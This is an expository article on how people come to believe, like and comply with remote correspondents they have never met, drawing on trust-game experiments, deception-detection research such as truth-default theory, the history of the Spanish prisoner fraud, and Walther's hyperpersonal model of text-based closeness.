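# Trust and manipulation between people who have never met: why text alone can win belief, affection and compliance

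## What does it mean to trust someone you have never met?

A remote correspondent is someone a person has never met and knows only through letters, messages, calls or other channels. People befriend such correspondents, fall in love with them, take their advice and send them money. Most correspondents are honest, but some are frauds. Psychologists, economists, communication researchers and criminologists have each studied part of this subject, mostly with little reference to one another's work. The subject now also includes large language models, the AI systems trained on text that underlie today's chatbots, because they have become good enough at conversation to take the correspondent's place.

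### Trust, belief, attachment and compliance

In everyday speech, "trust" covers several things that researchers measure separately. Here it means a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another person in the expectation that they will not abuse that vulnerability. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) quotes a similar interdisciplinary definition. Vulnerability is the important part of this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* draws on the philosopher Annette Baier to distinguish trust from reliance. Someone we trust can betray us, while someone we only rely on can merely disappoint us, as an alarm clock does when it breaks.

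Belief is narrower than trust and means taking a particular statement to be true. Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person turns to another for comfort and misses them when they are absent. Compliance is doing what another person asks, whatever one believes or feels.

Belief, affection, compliance and trust can each occur without the others. Suppose Maria has played an online word game with a stranger called Tom most evenings for a year. One night Tom writes that a thief has taken his wallet, and asks her to lend him $50 until Friday. Maria may believe the story but send nothing, because she hardly cares about Tom and doubts he would repay her. She may miss him badly when he stays away, but think he invented the theft and keep her money. Or she may think he is lying and find him dull, but send the $50 to stop the messages. Trust on its own is the oddest case. Maria has no idea whether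 the story is true and no special fondness for Tom, but she would willingly lend him $50, trusting him to repay it, and sends nothing only because her account is empty.

In that last case, Maria does hold one belief, that Tom will repay, but it is about Tom and not the wallet. Some philosophers think a person can trust while believing even less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who lend a teenager the car, thinking the teenager may well abuse their trust but hoping that being relied on will teach responsibility.

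A lie-detection experiment measures belief, a survey of people who miss their chatbot measures attachment, and a count of fraud victims measures compliance. These are different outcomes, so a large effect on one is weak evidence of a large effect on another.

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion

Tom can try to get the $50 in different ways. If he gives Maria true and relevant reasons, such as a police report she can check, he is persuading her. If he invents the theft, he is deceiving her, which means deliberately causing a false belief. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats. To threaten someone is to propose making them worse off if they refuse, rather than better off if they agree, as in an offer. Tom cannot use force from a distance, but he can threaten to publish Maria's private photographs. Most theorists add that the victim has to act because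 of the threat. In Kiener's example, a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity has complied without being coerced.

Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with ten ordinary tactics, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging and making someone doubt their own judgement. Defining manipulation as hidden influence makes it hard to include nagging and guilt trips, since the target usually notices them. A definition based on trickery has much the same problem, while one based on pressure covers nagging but leaves out tricks. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

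Manipulation here, following Rudinow, means influence that bypasses a person's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Deception therefore counts as manipulation whenever someone uses it to steer another person's conduct. An objection in the encyclopedia is that definitions of this kind don't explain what deception and exploiting a weakness have in common. That is a fair objection to a theory of manipulation, but it matters little in a description of fraud, because the same correspondent typically uses a false identity and exploits the target's guilt or loneliness together.

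"Bypassing" has to be read loosely, because almost every real tactic leaves the target doing some thinking. A guilty Maria still deliberates, but with more guilt than the situation deserves. The boundary between manipulation and innocent influence is also unclear. Dressing up for a job interview works more on impressions than on reasons, yet few people would call it manipulative.

### What a remote channel removes and what it leaves

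When you meet someone in person, you see their face, hear their voice, have a place to find them again, and often share some acquaintances. Text provides none of these, and a phone call provides only the voice. The face and voice reveal a good deal about age, background and mood, though how much they help in detecting lies is a separate question.

Losing the acquaintances and the place may matter more. Acquaintances can vouch for a person beforehand and shun them afterwards. *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, a 2025 chapter by Lin and Gelfand, describes research on collectivist societies in which close, mutually committed relationships assure people of cooperation, so they need less faith in strangers generally. A correspondent from outside the network has no standing in it to lose, and without a checkable address, a person they cheat doesn't know where to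 find them.

People who know each other only through text judge each other by words, timing and persistence. The words tell a story and express interest. A quick reply every evening suggests attention, and three months of daily letters look like commitment because keeping them up takes effort. That inference is reasonable as long as giving attention takes a lot of effort, but it fails when one writer keeps up dozens of such correspondences at once. People also tend to assume that others are being honest unless something triggers suspicion, a tendency researchers call the truth default.

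The exposure can also be entirely one-sided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Richard Holton's example of a confidence trickster who relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

### The trust game

Economists can measure trust between people who know almost nothing about each other. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, gave each of two anonymous players $10. The first player could send any part of it to the second. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the second player chose how much to send back. They played once, and the procedure hid each person's choices even from the experimenters. This ruled out reputation, contracts and fear of punishment as reasons to behave well.

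A selfish second player would set *y* at zero, because the second player moves last and loses a dollar for every dollar returned. A purely selfish first player foresees this and sends nothing, since sending *x* would leave only 10 − *x* dollars. Both players then end with $10. If the first player had sent everything, the pair would have had $40 between them instead of $20.

According to the summary in EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, however, 30 of the 32 real first players sent money. They sent $5.16 on average, and five sent all $10. Of the 28 partners who were sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the first player had sent. The average first player lost about 50 cents. Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs who had first read a report of these results, including the low returns. The first players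 in these pairs still sent $5.36 on average.

The finding has held up well. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) changed how they presented the game and prompted players to reason strategically. They expected the players to send less, but the players did not. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, first players sent 50% of their money and second players returned 37% of what they had available (reported in Lim and Yu, 2015, *Aging and wisdom*). When the experimenter triples the money, a sender breaks even at a return of one third, so trusting a stranger in this game earns very little. Most participants in such experiments have been students, but Kovacs and colleagues found similar figures, 60% sent and 34% returned, among 7,236 people in representative samples from six rich countries.

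This money may not all measure trust, because some of it is simple generosity. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews an experiment by the economist James Cox in which some second players could not return anything. First players still sent them $3.63 on average, compared with $5.97 in the ordinary game. In another experiment the paper covers, only 36% of the people who sent money expected to get back more than they had sent. Kovacs and colleagues found that the best predictor of sending was how much a person gave away in a separate game with no possible return, though it accounted for only 13% of the variation.

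People may also trust strangers partly out of politeness. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning in which people could keep $5 or risk it for a 46% chance of $10, a losing bet on average. When a lottery decided the outcome, 28.6% took the bet, compared with 54.3% when the outcome depended, at the same odds, on whether a stranger would behave decently. Fetchenhauer and Dunning attribute the difference to people's reluctance to signal distrust openly. In an earlier experiment by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, people instead demanded better odds from a person than from a lottery, apparently because betrayal hurts more than bad luck. The two designs differ in several respects, and the disagreement is unresolved.

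The stranger in the game tells no story, offers no compliments and makes no request, yet still receives about half the money. A fraudster who writes every day has many more ways to win trust. But the stakes in the game are around $10, the experimenter supplies the money, and the players know that an institution is running the session, so the result doesn't show what people would do with their savings. The evidence is also geographically limited. According to Lin and Gelfand, over 68% of the studies pooled in 2011 used North American or European samples. Participants in Africa sent less, which Lin and Gelfand take as a sign that people there build trust through relationships that the anonymous game leaves out.

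### Letters, telegraphs and the Spanish prisoner

People formed strong bonds at a distance long before computers. In January 1845 the poet Robert Browning wrote to Elizabeth Barrett, whom he had never met, that he loved her poems and loved her too. They exchanged letters for four months before they met, and married the next year. The composer Tchaikovsky and his patron Nadezhda von Meck agreed not to meet at all. Over about thirteen years they exchanged more than a thousand letters, many of them intimate, and for most of that time she paid him 6,000 roubles a year.

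The telegraph made the exchange almost immediate. Operators chatted along the line in slack hours, and some courted that way. Ella Cheever Thayer, a former operator, based her 1879 novel *Wired Love* on such a romance. The novel also shows how this kind of trust could be exploited, when a stranger walks into the heroine's office and passes himself off as the man she has been talking to.

Criminals had found it much earlier. The National Archives in London hold a police file on the "Spanish prisoner" swindle, a fraud believed to have begun in France in 1797 and spread worldwide. In a common version, a letter arrives from or about a man dying in a Spanish prison, sometimes supposedly a lost relative, who wants to leave the reader his fortune, but the reader must first pay some costs. The Appendix's *Proto-Spam* (2013) opens with a parody that has the main elements: a stranger in a cell, a compliment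 to the reader, and enemies who keep the prisoner from reaching his own family.

*The Spanish Prisoner*, a 1907 article in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, describes swindlers who asked for money only after their letters had established "confidence". They then requested a substantial sum to release a portmanteau that they said a creditor or the customs house had seized. The article adds that victims were unwilling to go to court and confess their foolishness, and that the swindlers knew it. Two years later, the British ambassador in Madrid was still warning newspaper readers that the gangs took thousands of pounds a year from the public. The MIT Press Reader's *A Brief History of the Internet's Favorite Scam* treats the "Nigerian prince" email as a descendant of this fraud.

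Romance fraud, in which the false correspondent poses as a lover, now follows much the same sequence as the prisoner's letters did. A stranger writes, and the reader believes the stranger is who they claim to be. Over many exchanges, the reader grows close to the stranger. The stranger then asks for something, and the reader complies, acting on the trust that belief and closeness have built. Honest correspondences can take the same course, as von Meck's did, and either kind can break off at any step.

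## Why do people believe strangers, and how well do they spot lies?

The Spanish prisoner fraud depended on the reader believing that there was a prisoner. People believe most of what they hear and read, and they are usually right to, even though believing such a letter looks foolish afterwards. The communication researcher Timothy Levine built truth-default theory around that observation. Some psychologists agree that people mostly believe each other but disagree with him about why.

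### Truth-default theory

In *Truth-Default Theory*, Levine (2014) argues that people presume others are honest without thinking about it. When Tom writes to Maria that he had pasta for dinner, it doesn't occur to her that he might be lying. Levine distinguishes this passive state from truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. Truth bias can persist even after people are asked to look out for lies.

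As evidence, Levine cites a then unpublished experiment by his colleague David Clare. Participants met or watched people who made true and false statements, some of them implausible. Clare asked some participants to write down what they had been thinking before anyone mentioned honesty, and fewer than 5% had considered whether the speaker was truthful. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, adds that many psychology experiments use an assistant who poses as a fellow participant, and that the real participants almost never suspect it. He is drawing on experience rather than measurement, but these assistants lie about who they are, as false correspondents do.

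Levine thinks the habit of believing others makes sense because conversation would be unworkable if everyone had to verify each sentence, and because most communication is honest. When he and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, the most common answer was zero, and a few people told most of the lies. Asking people how often they lie is an awkward method, but researchers have found the same lopsided pattern in Britain and the Netherlands, and in studies that used diaries.

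Levine also doubts that evolution equipped people to catch lies as they hear them. He proposes that societies instead deter lying, which parents, religions and legal systems condemn nearly everywhere. But deterrence does little against a correspondent who uses a false name and has no acquaintances in common with the person they are deceiving.

Something has to happen before a person stops believing. Levine lists five triggers, without claiming that the list is complete:

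- the speaker has an apparent motive to lie
- the speaker's manner seems dishonest
- the story contradicts itself
- the story contradicts known facts
- a third party gives a warning

Text weakens most of these clues to a lie. It conveys little of a person's manner. Maria knows few independent facts about Tom's life, and they have no mutual friend to warn her. Tom has no obvious motive to lie until he asks for something, which may come after a year of word games. He could still contradict himself, but he can reread his old messages before he writes a new one.

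In Levine's account, a strong enough trigger makes Maria suspicious, meaning that she temporarily suspends judgement and looks for evidence. If she finds enough to cross a second, higher threshold, she concludes that Tom is lying. Otherwise she eventually goes back to believing him, so a liar can sometimes escape detection just by waiting. Questioning Tom may not help her. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* describes a "probing effect", in which people are more likely to believe an answer if they have heard someone question the speaker, but are no better at telling whether it is true.

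### How accurate are people?

The standard figures come from a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo (2006), *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, which pooled 206 published and unpublished reports. In these, 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or a polygraph. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages of a little under a minute, half of them lies. Across all the studies, judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

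Accuracy also varied little between groups. Bond and DePaulo had scores for 292 groups of judges, and fewer than one in seven averaged more than 60%. The best group averaged 73%, which they put down to luck because the extreme scores came from small studies. Professionals such as police officers did no better than other people who judged the same messages. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, pooled 108 studies and found no significant relation between accuracy and a judge's confidence, age or education.

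Bond and DePaulo think people fail to spot lies partly because they expect a liar to be anxious and ashamed, but most liars find their own lies easy to excuse and so show little sign of either feeling. An honest person who is afraid of not being believed may fit that description much better. Levine agrees that seeming honest has little to do with being honest. He suspects that average accuracy at telling lies from truth exceeds 50% only because a small minority of people are terrible liars whom almost everyone catches.

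These experiments may make people look more alert than they are, since the experimenter has told them to look for lies. But they also make people look worse at spotting lies, because the judges had to decide on the spot, without investigating. When Hee Sun Park, Levine and others asked people how they had discovered lies in their own lives, most described evidence or a confession, often long after the lie. In another study that Levine cites, experts who could question suspected cheaters freely were right more than 90% of the time. So people can detect lies when they have enough time and either facts to check or skill in questioning. Maria has plenty of time, but she has few facts about Tom, and he can log off if he dislikes a question.

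### Judging text alone

On the evidence so far, people spot lies about as well from text alone as when they can also see and hear the speaker. In ten experimental comparisons that Bond and DePaulo pooled, people did better with written transcripts than with silent video. They did about equally well with transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, gave 246 people true and false autobiographical statements as transcripts, audio or video with sound, and again the format had no substantial effect. Apparently people can learn little from a speaker's face about whether the speaker is lying.

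The words are somewhat more informative. Deeb, Evans and Vrij (2023), in *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit*, report that truthful accounts are more detailed, more plausible and easier to verify than deceptive ones. Readers make poor use of these differences. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), meta-analyses find that ordinary people do no better than chance at telling deceptive statements from truthful ones, a result slightly below Bond and DePaulo's figure. Software has done a little better. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), the best of several trained models, a version of Llama 3, reached 64% on statements that mixed lies into largely true accounts, where chance was about 50%. Newer models may do better, but a lie surrounded by true material is evidently hard to detect from the wording alone. A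 false correspondent's letters may well mix truth and lies in this way, describing real weather and real opinions under an invented identity.

Letters also differ from transcripts of speech because a letter writer can spend an hour on a reply, and preparation seems to help liars a little. In Bond and DePaulo's experimental comparisons, judges were slightly less accurate about prepared messages than about spontaneous ones, and thought the prepared ones more truthful. But they thought transcripts less truthful than video with sound, so people may be a little warier of text.

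Most of these experiments used brief encounters, whereas a correspondence can last for months. Judges with some earlier exposure to a speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges with none. But familiarity also seems to make people more trusting. Across the studies, people judged about 65% of messages truthful when they talked to the speaker, compared with about 56% when they watched the speaker talk to someone else. These two figures come from different experiments, so other differences may explain part of the gap, but the controlled comparisons also found a difference in the same direction. Over a year, Maria would probably come to know Tom's habits better and also find it harder to think of him as a liar.

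### Why the share of lies matters

Nearly all of these experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies, which is unlike most of life. The share of lies among the messages a person receives is an example of a base rate, meaning how common something is in a population. Park and Levine published a simple formula in 2001 for how it affects accuracy:

accuracy = share of honest messages × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

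Suppose a trusting judge correctly identifies 90% of truths and 20% of lies. If 95% of messages are honest, the judge is right 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5% of the time. If only 10% are honest, accuracy drops to 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 20% = 27%, even though the judge is just as trusting. For every ten-point fall in the share of honest messages, the judge's accuracy falls by seven percentage points.

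The table applies the formula to this judge and three others. The average judge's accuracy rates come from Bond and DePaulo, and the other rates are invented.

| Judge | Right about truths | Right about lies | Score if 95% honest | Score if 50% honest | Score if 10% honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 20% | 86.5% | 55% | 27% |
| Suspicious | 20% | 90% | 23.5% | 55% | 83% |
| Average in experiments | 61% | 47% | 60.3% | 54% | 48.4% |
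| Believes everything | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% | 10% |

When truths and lies are equally common, the trusting and suspicious judges get the same score, but their scores would differ greatly in almost any other setting. The familiar 54% accuracy rate is therefore a poor guide to how well people do outside the laboratory. Where 95% of messages are honest, a judge who believes every message gets the best score. Someone who is bad at detecting lies and starts looking for them among friends will mostly accuse honest people.

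Among acquaintances, the share of honest messages is probably high. A colleague who lies about a sick child risks exposure by anyone who knows the family, and must keep working with the people who heard the lie. The share is lower among unsolicited messages from strangers, partly because those constraints are missing and partly because each dishonest person sends far more messages. Suppose that 1,000 people write to strangers and ten of them are frauds. If each honest person writes to one stranger and each fraud writes to 500, the frauds send 5,000 of the 5,990 first messages, or 83%. The trusting judge would be right about 32% of the time on those messages, even though 99% of the people writing were honest. These numbers are made up, but the effect is general, because the people with the most reason to contact strangers in bulk are the ones who profit from it. Bond and DePaulo make the related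 point that liars who can choose where to lie should pick places where people are trusting.

Many people learn from years with family, friends and colleagues that others are mostly honest. That is true, but it is a mistake to rely on it when judging an unexpected message from a stranger.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is a serious limitation. You could lose your savings by believing a fake fiancé, but believing a friend who falsely claims to like your cooking does no harm. Levine therefore recommends trust where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, and suspicion where lies are common or damaging.

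In Levine's experiments, however, judges who had been warned caught more lies but also rejected more truths, so their overall accuracy barely changed. The two effects cancelled out because the judges saw equal numbers of truths and lies. In an inbox where 90% of messages were lies, the same shift would greatly improve accuracy. In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) report experiments in which distrust made people less accurate about both truths and lies. Levine finds this hard to reconcile with hundreds of earlier results. Their experiments used only a few speakers, and his theory predicts that such experiments will produce erratic findings, because some honest people look dishonest and some liars look sincere.

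### Is belief really a default?

The psychologist Chris Street argues that people usually believe each other because it is a sensible guess, not because they do so by default. *ALIED* (Street, 2015) proposes that people are "adaptive lie detectors" who combine evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession or an odd lack of detail, with general knowledge of the situation, such as how often people in it lie. When the evidence about the statement is weak, which it usually is, people fall back on the general knowledge. Since most people in most situations are honest, this produces a truth bias.

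Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, describe this as Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a prior expectation in proportion to the strength of new evidence. If 95% of statements are true, the odds of honesty are 19 to 1. If a speaker then hesitates in a way that is twice as common among liars, the odds fall to 9.5 to 1, and the statement is still about 90% likely to be true. Weak evidence changes little when the prior expectation is strong, but if half of all statements were lies, the same hesitation would leave only a 33% chance of honesty.

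In *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015) told 80 people about a trivia game whose players had a chance to cheat and all later denied cheating. The participants first learned how often each of four behaviours, such as a higher-pitched voice, went with a truthful denial. The experimenters then told some participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat, and told the others that it was so hard that most must have cheated. When a player's behaviour was equally common in truths and lies, participants who thought the game was easy judged 67% of denials truthful, compared with 41% for those who thought it was hard. The more informative the behaviour was, the less the description of the game affected their judgements.

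A fixed tendency to believe would not produce 41%. Street also points to experiments in which people judged someone to be lying as quickly as they judged someone to be honest, and others in which truth bias shrank once people could answer "unsure". If people believed by default, they should have needed extra time to disbelieve, and the "unsure" option should have made little difference. He also objects that the theory is hard to refute, because Levine's list of triggers is open-ended and a defender can explain any case of disbelief by finding a trigger afterwards.

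Levine has a reasonable reply to the experiments. Street's participants knew from the first trial that their job was to judge honesty, so on Levine's theory they had already left the default state. They were also reading short descriptions of imaginary players, which is quite different from reading a letter. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine says he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data, even among participants he had made suspicious.

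Street's evidence is about how people judge honesty once they wonder whether someone is lying, and he seems to be right that they then use what they know of the situation. Clare's experiment and the undetected laboratory assistants are about whether people wonder at all, and they favour Levine. Levine and Street agree that their theories predict much of the same behaviour, but the differences could matter to someone reading a message from a stranger. If Street is right, people who learn that most unsolicited investment offers are fraudulent should automatically doubt the next one. If Levine is right, that knowledge helps only if something brings it to mind as they read the message, and a friendly note about a word game may not.

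### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued more broadly against the view that people are gullible. They reason that people would have evolved to stop listening to others if listening had done them more harm than good, so listeners must have had some way to filter out bad information. They call the mental mechanisms that do this epistemic vigilance. People compare what they hear with what they already believe, and they judge whether the speaker is competent and well disposed towards them. Much of this happens without effort. The paper compares it to walking down a busy street, where people pass each other without apparent concern but react at once if someone veers towards them.

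Levine's explanation of why communication survives relies more on the punishment of liars, so the two accounts differ on how much filtering the listener does. Some of the evidence that Street reviews supports vigilance. In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people cannot understand a statement without at first believing it. Later researchers suggested that his results hold only for uninformative statements about which people have no background knowledge. Children as young as four take account of good evidence about a particular speaker when they have it. In Levine's own experiments, people believed almost all confessions but often doubted denials, so they were considering what the speaker had to gain.

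Mercier takes the argument further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He reviews propaganda, advertising and political campaigns and concludes that they mostly fail when they go against what people already think or want. He also argues that people who repeat a wild rumour seldom act as if it were true. In his view, people are hard to fool on important matters, and they more often reject good information than accept bad information.

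This is a good argument about messages that conflict with people's beliefs or interests, and it fits the fact that most people who receive a fraudulent letter throw it away. It is less reassuring about a patient correspondent. Tom's claim to be a widowed engineer in Rotterdam conflicts with nothing Maria knows, and believing it does her no harm at the time. It matters only months later, when he asks for money and she has to decide whether to trust him. If she then asks herself whether he means her well, she has a year of friendly messages as evidence. She may be properly vigilant and still be misled, because Tom manufactured that evidence.

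On this reading, vigilance and the truth default are largely compatible. Both allow for easy belief in plausible, low-stakes claims, and both predict doubt when a claim clashes with known facts or the speaker has an obvious motive to lie. They differ over whether people check claims before anything seems wrong. On Levine's account, Maria doesn't check Tom's messages until something triggers suspicion, while on Sperber and Mercier's she checks all along and finds nothing wrong. Clare's experiment cannot settle this, because people would not write down checks they were unaware of making.

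## How can text alone make two people feel close?

Maria could believe everything Tom writes without caring about him, so affection needs a separate explanation. For years, many researchers doubted that people could develop much affection through text.

### Why researchers expected text to be cold

In 1976 the psychologists John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie argued that the fewer nonverbal signals a channel carries, the less warmth and involvement its users feel. Other researchers soon applied the idea to communication by computer. A related theory held that people who can't see or hear each other lose their sense of whom they are dealing with, and so become self-absorbed, hard to influence and quick to insult. The communication researcher Joseph Walther notes in *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations* that many experiments supported the prediction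 of less warmth.

Many of these experiments gave groups of strangers a short time to reach a decision, and Walther suspected that the time limit made them cold toward each other. His *Group and Interpersonal Effects in International Computer-Mediated Collaboration* (1997) describes how he and two colleagues pooled the published studies to check. People using computers kept to the task when time was short, or when they only thought it was, and were friendlier when they had no time limit.

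According to Walther's social information processing theory, published in 1992, people want to get to know others and to be liked whatever the channel, so when they can't smile or lean forward, they express the same things through wording and timing. Walther also argued that closeness takes longer to develop by text, because a typed message carries less information than speech from someone you can see, but that it can eventually reach the same level.

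Walther, Loh and Granka tested the first claim in 2005. Pairs discussed a controversial issue in person or by chat, and the experimenters privately asked one member of each pair to become more or less friendly, by any means they chose. In person, tone of voice conveyed the change most, followed by body movement, and the words made no significant difference. In chat, the words explained at least as much of the variation in perceived friendliness as voice and body movement did in person.

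The evidence on how quickly people grow close through text is less clear. Walther and Judee Burgoon followed groups over several discussions, expecting those who talked by computer to start out less affectionate than those who met in person, then catch up. But the two kinds of group barely differed at the start, and both became more affectionate. Walther thought this was because the groups knew they would talk again, which makes people friendlier and more curious. A follow-up experiment found that the prospect of a long partnership mattered more to people working by computer than to people who met. If that is right, Maria's expectation that Tom will be there tomorrow evening partly makes up for not seeing his face.

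Text also feels worse when a better channel is available. In an experiment by Walther and Natalya Bazarova, groups that had only one channel felt equally close whether they used chat, voice or video or met in person. Groups that had two channels felt more distant when using the poorer one. This helps explain why office workers complain about e-mail, while people who know each other only through letters can become devoted.

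Nicholas Epley and Justin Kruger revived the early view in 2005. They gave interviewers a false idea of a stranger's intelligence, which persisted after an interview by text but not after one by voice. But the text interviewers had no live partner. They received typed transcripts of what someone else had said aloud, whereas people who know they are typing choose their words to make up for the missing voice. Walther, DeAndrea and Tong let real pairs converse freely in a 2010 study, *Computer-Mediated Communication Versus Vocal Communication and the Attenuation of Pre-Interaction Impressions*. Text corrected false expectations about as well as voice did, and sometimes left a better impression.

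### The hyperpersonal model

Some results went further than social information processing theory had predicted. Walther (1995), in *Relational Aspects of Computer-mediated Communication*, reported surprisingly positive exchanges between people working by computer. A year later he proposed that text can sometimes make people closer than comparable conversation in person, and he called such communication hyperpersonal. The four parts of his model concern the sender, the receiver, the channel and the feedback between the two people.

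Suppose Tom is honest and likes Maria. One evening she loses badly at their word game and writes that her father went into hospital that morning. Tom types that he is sorry, but he is exhausted and going to bed. He deletes the part about going to bed, asks what the doctors have said, and adds that he remembers sitting up all night when his own mother was ill.

**Selective self-presentation.** Tom has told Maria nothing false, but he has shown his concern and hidden his tiredness, which she would have noticed in person. Senders also make themselves likeable in less obvious ways. In an experiment that Walther describes, one member of each online pair tried to make the other like or dislike them while they discussed hamburgers. How much the partner liked them depended on how often they agreed and what they said about the partner's favourite hamburger. Some senders also give false information.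 Catalina Toma and colleagues compared online daters with their profiles and found that most had misstated their age, height or weight.

**Idealising by the receiver.** Maria has little to go on except one thoughtful message from Tom. She concludes that he is kind and imagines the rest of him to match. If he had been curt, she might have been just as quick to think him cold. Jeffrey Hancock and Philip Dunham found that people who met by text formed less detailed but more extreme impressions of each other than people who met in person, according to *Hyperpersonal Model*, a summary of the theory by the university research group AURA Lab.

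Walther's 1997 experiment shows how far this filling-in can go. For several weeks, 54 students in the United States and England wrote essays together by e-mail, in groups with members from both countries. Some expected to keep the same partners for a second assignment, and others expected new ones. Walther also varied whether the instructions stressed the group or its members as individuals. The students then rated their overseas partners, whom they had never seen, on nine-point scales.

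| Groups whose instructions stressed the group | Affection | Physical attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Same partners for both assignments | 6.03 | 5.13 |
| New partners for the second assignment | 5.02 | 4.31 |

Students rated their unseen partners as better looking when they expected to keep working with them. Ratings of partners at the students' own university fell in between, at 5.68 for affection and 4.90 for looks. Walther concludes that computer communication magnifies whatever tendency is already present, in either direction. However, each condition had only 12 to 15 students, and the comparison with local partners was not statistically reliable. When the instructions stressed individuals, expecting to stay together did not make students warmer.

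**Time to compose.** Tom could delete his first attempt because Maria was not watching him write it. He also didn't have to manage his face or react to hers, so he could concentrate fully on the wording. Walther tested this by recording students' keystrokes as they wrote to someone they believed was a professor, a fellow student or an unappealing high-school pupil. They generally edited more for the more desirable partners, and independent raters rated the more edited messages as more affectionate. But male students who thought they were writing to a high-school boy edited more, and wrote more warmly, than those writing to a male professor or fellow student. Walther suggests they were trying to head off an unpleasant conversation.

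People seem to become friendly through text even when replies are immediate. Walther originally thought that correspondence encouraged friendliness because people could answer when they had time, without the pressure of a meeting. Later researchers also found plenty of friendliness in real-time chat. In an online sword-fighting game, players made more social remarks than remarks about the game, even during duels.

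**Feedback.** Maria replies that Tom always knows what to say. He likes being that person, so he writes first thing the next morning to ask about her father, which he might otherwise have forgotten. Her flattering idea of him is now a little more accurate, and she has more reason to believe it.

People can come to behave as others expect them to, an effect psychologists call behavioural confirmation. In a 1977 experiment by Mark Snyder and colleagues, photographs of other people led men to believe that the women they were talking to by telephone were attractive or unattractive. Listeners who heard only the women's side of the recordings judged the supposedly attractive women to have different personalities from the others, because the women had responded to how the men treated them. Writers can also come to see themselves as they have presented themselves. Amy Gonzales and Jeffrey Hancock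 asked people to answer questions as though they were extraverted or introverted. Those who posted their answers on a blog afterwards described their own personalities as closer to the role. In a later experiment, the shift was larger when someone had sent feedback confirming the performance.

Researchers have mostly tested the four parts one at a time, and AURA Lab points out that the model often doesn't specify which part should matter most. The model therefore explains why a particular correspondence became intense better than it predicts which ones will. It doesn't require either person to be dishonest, although a fraudster can use all four processes deliberately.

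### Self-disclosure and feeling understood

Maria's message about her father was self-disclosure, which means telling another person private facts, feelings or memories about oneself. Disclosure alone doesn't create closeness. If Tom had replied with only his next move in the game, she would probably have felt foolish for mentioning her father. The psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver describe intimacy as a process in which each person feels that the other understands, accepts and cares about their inner self. This quality in a partner is called responsiveness, and intimacy depends on whether Maria perceives it. Tom's question about the doctors shows that he read her message properly, and text conveys that as well as speech does.

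Text seems to encourage disclosure, at least between strangers. In 2002 Lisa Tidwell and Walther compared strangers getting acquainted by text with others doing so in person. Walther reports that personal questions and disclosures made up a larger share of what the text pairs said, and that their disclosures were more intimate. One reason may be that people have to ask by text about things they could see in person, such as a stranger's rough age. That would explain the number of questions better than the intimacy of the answers. The text pairs also may not have asked or disclosed more in total, because exchanging the same number of words takes several times longer by text.

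The same disclosure may also have a stronger effect in text. Crystal Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock had an assistant reveal several personal things to a participant, either by chat or in person. Participants who received the disclosures by chat felt more intimacy and were more likely to think that the assistant had opened up because of their relationship. This belief accounted statistically for the difference in intimacy. Maria may likewise take it as a sign of Tom's affection for her when he tells her about his mother's illness, though he tells everybody that story.

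People also come to like those to whom they have disclosed something, as Nancy Collins and Lynn Miller found when they pooled earlier research in 1994. Maria may therefore grow fonder of Tom partly because of what she has told him, even if he has told her little. Walther hypothesizes that people who disclose more by text may mistake the effect of their own openness for a special bond with the other person.

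### The Fast Friends procedure

Psychologists can make strangers feel close in less than an hour. Aron, Melinat and colleagues did this in a university psychology class, as they report in *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997). They paired students who didn't know each other, avoiding matches between people who disagreed on anything important to either of them. Each pair spent 15 minutes on each of three sets of questions, taking turns reading them aloud from slips, and both partners answered every question. The questions became steadily more personal, from whom they would most like to invite to dinner to when they had last cried in front of someone. Other pairs spent the same 45 minutes on small talk.

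Afterwards the students moved apart and rated how close they felt. For one measure, each student looked at seven pairs of circles labelled for the student and the partner, which overlapped to different degrees, and picked the pair that best described the relationship. On a combined seven-point scale, the pairs of students who had disclosed averaged 4.06 and those who had made small talk averaged 3.25. The difference was 0.88 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology study.

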